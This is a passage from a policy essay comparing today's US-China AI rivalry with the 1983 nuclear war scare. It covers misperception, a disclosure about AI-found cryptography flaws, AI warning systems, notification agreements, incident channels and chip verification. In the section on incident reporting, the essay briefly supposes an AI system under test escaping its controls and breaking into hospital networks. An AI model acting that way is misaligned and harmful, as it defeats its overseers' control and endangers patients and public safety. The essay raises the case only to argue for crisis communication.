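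There is usually no launch to detect, so there is less to pre-empt. The attack might consist of a rival quietly becoming stronger, so a leader cannot wait for clear signs of it and may feel that he must act early and on poor evidence. Cyberattacks make this worse because they could leave two governments each expecting to win the same war. Rendall and colleagues note that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that its systems were already compromised.

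Private AI developers add a source of confusion that Soviet analysts did not face when NATO announced 108 Pershing II launchers. AI companies have commercial reasons, such as attracting investors, to exaggerate what their models can do, and security reasons to hide some of it. A foreign analyst must also guess how much a company's government knows about its work and how much of it the government controls.

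The mixture of civilian and military uses gives a rival more reason not to attack, since destroying a large data centre would also hurt hospitals, banks and shops, including some in the attacker's own country. But it also makes peaceful investment harder to recognise, which was one of Jervis's conditions for a severe security dilemma. Katzke and Futerman disagree, and expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and to stand outside the ordinary economy. That might be true of a secret government project at a remote site, but at present the companies with the most advanced models also sell AI to the public, often from the same kind of data centre.

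AI could most easily add to the danger of an ordinary war in Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues think that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into a war. Similarly, the CIA found that the Pershing II gave Soviet commanders an added incentive to strike first only once they thought NATO was about to use nuclear weapons. In a crisis over Taiwan, American and Chinese commanders would already be watching each other's ships and aircraft for signs of attack. Leaders who also expected to lose the AI race would have less reason to wait, and pre-emption would again be the main worry.

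### What could Beijing infer from the cryptography statement?

In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed discoveries that show how much a rival might have to guess. On 2 December three American federal bodies announced that "American SI [superintelligence] companies have disclosed discoveries" affecting some of the cryptography used to keep messages secret and prove who sent them. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), the three bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat. On the same day the National Security Agency, one of the three, issued its own notice calling the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information.

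Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. They said they had promptly told the American government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not name any algorithm, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They wrote that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. They urged everyone to switch to those standards and promised to move their own systems by mid-2027.

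No Chinese official appears to have responded in the first few days, so the following is conjecture about how a suspicious analyst in Beijing might reason.

Such an analyst would notice that the American government had learned of the weaknesses before anyone else outside the companies, and that nobody would say how long before. The National Security Agency could have spent those weeks or months reading Chinese communications, or planning to. Foreign intelligence services are widely thought to store encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later, and switching to new standards does not protect messages already recorded.

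The analyst would also learn that American companies had stronger models than any they had released, so the public ones were a poor guide to American capability. He would also see that the companies and the state had a close relationship. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that the White House circulated the joint statement alongside one from Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton called cooperation between the companies and the government essential to "America's commercial leadership and our national security". An American could read this as reassurance that responsible people were in charge, while a reader in Beijing might take it as confirmation that the companies were part of the national security system.

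The same facts also support a much calmer reading. A government that wanted to exploit the weaknesses would have had good reason to keep them secret, because each organisation that changes its cryptography, including those in China, leaves one fewer target. By warning the world, the companies gave up much of whatever advantage secrecy offered. Breaking codes also would not by itself disarm a nuclear power. It might help an attacker disrupt command and control, but only if the victim's military networks depended on the affected mathematics.

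As with the signs that RYaN collected, the effect of the disclosure depends on what the analyst already believed. Suppose, to use invented numbers, he sees a 90 per cent chance that a well-meaning American government would have let the companies issue such a warning, and a 30 per cent chance that one bent on exploiting the discovery would have done so, perhaps because it expected the secret to leak. If he began by putting the chance of exploitation at 10 per cent, he should lower it to under 4 per cent. If he began at 80 per cent, he should lower it only to 57 per cent, so he would still think exploitation more likely than not after reading a disclosure meant to be reassuring.

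Above all, the Americans may not have a monopoly. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that "American labs are not the only research labs". The cryptographer Bruce Schneier expects other researchers to reproduce the findings soon with other AI systems and thinks somebody may already have done so, according to the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技 (*OpenAI与Anthropic加强最强模型管控，不公开密码学研究方法*, 2026).

Chinese systems have already found weaknesses in other cryptography. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026) describes a study in which researchers at universities in Finland and China credited Chinese models with helping them find 63 flaws, 25 of them critical, in technology meant to withstand future computers. The Chinese company MiniMax has announced that its newest internal model found previously unknown defects in cryptographic designs and turned several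 theoretical attacks into ones that take seconds or minutes. 智东西's *OpenAI与Anthropic发现密码体系缺陷 呼吁后量子密码迁移* (2026) presents this alongside the American news as a Chinese breakthrough in the same field. Although these results do not show that Chinese laboratories know what the Americans know, they make it harder for anyone in Beijing to believe that the United States has a lead China cannot match, and a leader who thinks he can keep up has less reason to attack.

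Chinese press coverage was fairly calm that week. On 2 December, *AI破解加密传言反转，但OpenAI模型仅用五小时完成高难度网攻测试* (南, 2026) dismissed rumours that AI had broken RSA-2048, a widely used encryption standard, because there was no public evidence. Two days later the state broadcaster CGTN relayed the American warning in *NSA and Big Tech sound alarm over AI threat to encryption* (2026). But Soviet newspapers did not reveal what the KGB was telling its officers in February 1983, and the Chinese security services are no more likely to publish their conclusions.

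### AI as a new RYaN

Governments could also use AI to watch for an attack, as the KGB tried to do with its indicators and its computer model. Blank overstates the computer model's role when he argues that the United States and the Soviet Union nearly stumbled into war in 1983 because the Soviets relied on software whose predictions rested on false assumptions. PFIAB found no link between the KGB's model and Soviet war plans. Blank's general warning is sounder, because when designers build their fears into an automated forecast, its users can mistake those fears for measurements.

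Modern AI could correct some of RYaN's faults. It could compare current counts of blood drives and full car parks with those of the past ten years, which the KGB apparently never did. Rendall and colleagues mention the hope that AI might be less prone than people to the emotions and mental shortcuts that cause misperception. They also cite a warning by James Johnson, who studies AI and nuclear weapons, that systems trained on human data will inherit the biases of the states that build them. For example, a Soviet AI trained on the files of officers who had lived through 1941 might have reproduced their suspicion.

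No surprise nuclear attack has ever happened, so the system would have no real examples to learn from. Engineers would have to use theory, exercises or older wars to teach it what such an attack looks like, much as the KGB's programmers did.

Monitoring more indicators also produces more false alarms. The KGB listed a few hundred indicators, but an AI system might follow 10,000 streams of data, from satellite images to electricity use. Even if each stream produced a false alarm only once in ten years, the system would raise about 1,000 a year, or nearly three a day. Analysts would soon learn to ignore single alarms, so designers would have the system report only combinations of them. Analysts would then rely on the system to pick out the combinations that mattered, and in a crisis they might have little time to check its choices.

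If both sides used such systems, each might react to the other's reactions. An American system could flag Chinese precautions, and American commanders could respond by raising their readiness, which a Chinese system would then flag. In November 1983, Perroots's advice to wait helped prevent such a cycle. A warning system that had given the reports he read a high risk score would have made that advice harder to give.

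## What can lower the danger while both sides keep building?

Leonard Perroots had only incomplete reports when he advised his commander to wait in November 1983. Over the next six years, the superpowers agreed to notify each other in advance of many exercises and missile launches. These agreements didn't require either side to give up weapons, and they left officers like Perroots with less to guess.

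### A warning before Night Train 84

The earliest known attempts to lower the danger stayed inside the American government. On 3 April 1984 the United States was due to begin a set of exercises led by Night Train 84, in which headquarters around the world would rehearse nuclear procedures. The navy would also fire a real Poseidon submarine missile. Colin Powell warned that others might see the exercise as a sign that Washington meant to use its weapons. On 29 March, Meyer (1984) told CIA director William Casey in *Memorandum From the Vice Chairman of the National Intelligence Council* that if Able Archer had scared the Soviets, these exercises "could really frighten them".

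In the readable part of this memorandum, Meyer asked whether Casey wanted to tell the American defence secretary that Soviet concern might be "considerably higher than generally believed". He also passed on a general's advice that the National Security Agency should re-examine how the Soviets had reacted to Able Archer. The National Security Archive sees in the memorandum a wish to warn Moscow. The readable text doesn't propose telling Moscow, but censors have removed eight paragraphs and an eleven-page attachment, which may contain such a proposal.

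Even the modest version would have been useful, because commanders can't make an exercise less alarming unless someone tells them it's alarming. But Meyer wrote only five days before the exercises began, which left little time to change them.

### Notice of troops, missiles and bombers

Telling the other side in advance took longer to arrange. In September 1986, 35 states, including every member of NATO and the Warsaw Pact, agreed in Stockholm on rules for military exercises in Europe. Marshal Akhromeyev, by then chief of the Soviet General Staff, had come in person to say that the Soviet Union would accept inspections on its soil. The two superpowers then reached three agreements with each other.

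| Agreement | What it required | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Stockholm, 1986 | 42 days' notice of field exercises with at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks; foreign observers at exercises of 17,000 or more; inspections at short notice | Headquarters exercises; separate naval and air exercises |
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, 1987 | An office in each capital, staffed day and night, to exchange notices over a direct link | Talks between leaders in a crisis, which stayed on the hotline |
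| Missile launches, 1988 | At least 24 hours' notice of every launch of a long-range land-based or submarine-launched ballistic missile, with the launch and impact areas | Shorter-range missiles; other countries' rockets |
| Strategic exercises, 1989 | 14 days' notice of one major exercise with heavy bombers each year | Any other nuclear exercise |

The 1988 agreement would have covered the Poseidon launch of 1984. The Stockholm rules would have covered Reforger and the other large field exercises of Autumn Forge, which Akhromeyev remembered as NATO's most dangerous. They would not have covered the American naval exercise near Kamchatka in April 1983 or Able Archer itself, which was a headquarters exercise.

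A simple example with invented figures shows how advance notice of troop movements can reduce misperception. Suppose a rival moves troops 2,010 times, 2,000 times for ordinary manoeuvres and 10 times to prepare a real attack. If it announces none of these movements, the chance that any one of them is preparation for an attack is 10 in 2,010, or about 0.5 per cent. Now suppose it announces 95 per cent of its ordinary manoeuvres and, as a disguise, half of its attack preparations. The chance is then 5 in 1,905, or about 0.26 per cent, for an announced movement and 5 in 105, or nearly 5 per cent, for an unannounced one.

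Announcing an exercise makes it look only somewhat safer, because an attacker can announce one too. Announcements help more by letting analysts focus on the hundred or so movements that nobody announced, instead of worrying equally about 2,000. Observers and inspectors also help by checking that the troops do what the announcement described.

Failing to pass on notice of a rocket launch can be dangerous. On 25 January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from northern Norway. The Norwegian government had told Moscow of the launch weeks earlier, but the message did not reach the Russian radar crews, who reported a possible missile attack. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time.

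It is hard to show that these agreements prevented anything. American inspectors visited a Soviet exercise near Minsk in August 1987, which would have been hard to imagine in 1983. But by then the war scare had faded, Gorbachev was in power and the treaty on medium-range missiles was almost ready, so the agreements may have resulted from lower tension more than they caused it. The KGB also reported calmly on Able Archer 87, but none of the rules covered that exercise. Russia's conduct in February 2023, during its war in Ukraine, is better evidence that such agreements are useful. It suspended the last treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons but said it would go on exchanging launch notices under the 1988 agreement. It evidently valued the notices even when it wanted little else from Washington.

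### What Washington and Beijing have written down

The United States and China have started to talk about AI, but most of their agreements are much less specific. When their officials met in Geneva in May 2024, the US sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*.

That November, in Lima, President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, as the White House recorded in its written account of the meeting. The commitment is narrow, and neither side can verify it, but it is probably easy to keep, since few leaders would want to hand that decision to a machine.

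The official AI talks then lapsed. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, called it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without any. In May 2026 Donald Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to restart them, Xinhua reported in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The two governments had held a first session by 24 September, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026), although Trump was publicly rejecting AI guardrails at the time. Chinese officials therefore had to decide whether the president or his negotiators represented American policy.

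Xi's state visit to Washington that week produced the firmest text so far. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists a regular AI dialogue, with the next exchange in November, and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House's version, which is almost identical but calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name.

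Neither text defines what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which events would justify using the channel or what each side would have to report. The Cold War agreements were far more exact, down to the number of tanks. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, still welcomed the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management. In ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), he said the emphasis suggested an effort to make stability last beyond the two leaders' personal diplomacy.

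The channel's design matters because Chinese officials do not always answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) calls for regular contact before a crisis. Staff at the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers exchanged routine notices, so they knew the line worked and what a normal message looked like. Officials who kept an AI channel only for emergencies would first use it in a crisis, without that experience.

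### What they have only said

It is unclear whether the exchange planned for November took place. On 11 November, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, had said the United States and China had launched a new dialogue on AI. He may have meant a new meeting or only the arrangement announced in September.

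Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026), they agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability". China's official account, reproduced in *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone, 2026), adds that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep AI "always under human control".

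Bessent made the most specific claim the next day, in a television interview. He said the leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The report relies on his spoken remarks and mentions no written text. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. The leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

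Bessent's wording covers more than the 2024 statement, but it is looser. A cyberattack might not count as a "major military operation", and an officer who approves a machine's recommendation within seconds is "involved". Requiring human control would also have done little about the danger of 1983, because humans made every important decision that autumn and the risk was that they would misunderstand each other. Such a rule prevents a machine from starting a war by itself, but a frightened leader could still start one after reading a machine's warning.

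### Reporting incidents and training runs

AI incidents are the most promising subject for notification, because the other side may see their effects. Suppose an AI system that an American company is testing escapes its controls and breaks into Chinese hospital networks. Chinese investigators could trace the attack to the United States but would struggle to tell whether anyone had ordered it. A paper on the website of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy warns that governments could easily mistake such incidents for intentional escalation. A prompt message admitting the accident would give Beijing another explanation before it retaliated. A deliberate attacker could also claim an accident, so the message should include something the victim can use and check, such as a way to shut the intruder out.

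In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other at once about any accidental or unauthorised incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation. An AI agreement could follow this precedent, but list examples of events to report instead of using the word "incident".

Notices of training runs would be much harder to make useful than launch notices. Governments could set a threshold in computing operations, as Biden did in 2023 when he ordered American companies to tell their own government about runs above 10²⁶ operations, an order Trump later revoked. But launch notices work because satellites and radars detect every launch, so officers can match each one to a message. Nobody outside a data centre sees a training run begin or end. In the calculation above, the unannounced movements stood out because analysts could see them. A rival who can't see an unannounced run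 has no way to notice that it is missing from the list of notices.

Several other Cold War measures have no AI counterpart for the same reason. Observers at a manoeuvre could count tanks, but a visitor to a data centre cannot tell by looking whether the machines are running a bank's software or training a model to find flaws in it. Inspectors under the 1987 treaty could watch crews destroy a missile, whereas a company that deletes a model in front of inspectors may have kept a copy.

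### Checking the chips

AI chips are easier to find than the programs that run on them. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed an inspection system based on this in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* Each advanced chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model it was working on. The owner would keep records of its training runs, and inspectors would check that the fingerprints from a sample of chips matched those records. Governments would also track chips from the factory onwards so that nobody could build up a secret stock.

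The sample can be small. If a hidden run uses 1 per cent of a country's declared chips, the chance that a random sample of 300 includes none of them is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. But if the run uses undeclared chips, checking every declared one would find nothing. The scheme therefore depends on a complete register, much as the 1987 treaty depended partly on American inspectors who watched the gates of a Soviet missile factory. A register of American exports would no longer be enough, because China is building its own chip industry. In the interview after Shenzhen, Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of the American chips they could buy.

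Even a perfect register of chips would measure each side's effort but not the ability of its models. Researchers who find a better training method can build a stronger model with the same chips, which is the kind of sudden breakthrough a rival may fear. With checks on chips, Beijing or Washington could rule out one of the worst possibilities, that the other had an enormous secret project, but could not tell how close the known projects were to a decisive strategic advantage.

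### What reassurance could cost

The most obvious objection to such openness is that it helps an attacker. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes states that sabotage each other's AI projects, and a saboteur could use a notice of the place and date of a large run to decide where and when to strike. Incident reports would also reveal weaknesses. According to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, former American officials have argued for AI safety talks because the talks give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Chinese security officials can read that too, and may tell their negotiators to say less.

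Governments can share information about their AI programmes in ways that limit the risk of sabotage. Satellites already show where the large data centres are, so reporting total computing power, or reporting a training run after it has finished, would give away little that a saboteur needs. Letting foreign inspectors near the chips would be riskier, because they might steal the model or learn how to damage it.

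Governments can also fake reassurance. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme, partly in institutes that appeared to do civilian research. AI development would be at least as easy to hide behind ordinary work. A promise is more reassuring when breaking it would leave traces. This is a reason to start with agreements on incidents and chips and to expect little from general declarations.

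An honest offer may also fail. Asia Times reported that before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the advantage. If leaders in Beijing shared this view, they would have had reason to see the offer as weakness and wait for better terms, as supporters of the arming track would have predicted.

Some kinds of restraint would reduce the American lead much more than others. If Chinese models trail by nine months, a notice that delayed each American run by two weeks would use up about a twentieth of the lead, and less if China had to wait too. A six-month pause by the United States alone would use up two-thirds. An American who thinks a long lead protects his country could therefore accept notices and still reject the pause. In any case, the American government is not offering to slow down. It tightened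 its limits on China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent said afterwards that American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

### Restraint and imagination at home

Countries can take some precautions without reaching an agreement or exposing secrets. American leaders, for example, could stop describing AI as a race that one country will win. Berkowitz notes that Trump has said beating China is the main thing that matters. Softer words would not prove good intentions, because a leader with hostile intentions could use them too. But threatening words give a suspicious analyst additional evidence, and dropping them would not slow any training runs. This would be difficult because politicians and executives use such language to win votes and investment at home.

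Governments could also appoint analysts to argue the rival's view. The American assessment of November 1983 was based on the acknowledged assumption that Soviet judgements resembled American ones, and nobody had the job of challenging it. After the alarm of June 1984, the CIA began issuing regular Strategic Warning Reports on worrying trends, according to the National Security Archive. Watching the rival more closely would not necessarily show Americans how their own exercises looked from Moscow.

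Analysts given that task would use only information the rival could have. Before an exercise, a new chip rule or an announcement about AI, they would write the most alarming report that a competent foreign officer might send home, then look for an easy change that would weaken it. For example, if such a team had read a draft of the December 2026 cryptography statement, it might have pointed out that withholding the dates of discovery let Beijing imagine a long period of secret code-breaking. The companies could then have considered whether publishing the dates would do any harm.

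Such analysts could misread the rival, and their superiors could ignore them. In 1984 the rules kept the warning officer's doubts out of the August estimate. A team arguing the Chinese view would need the right to include its dissent in the paper the president reads.
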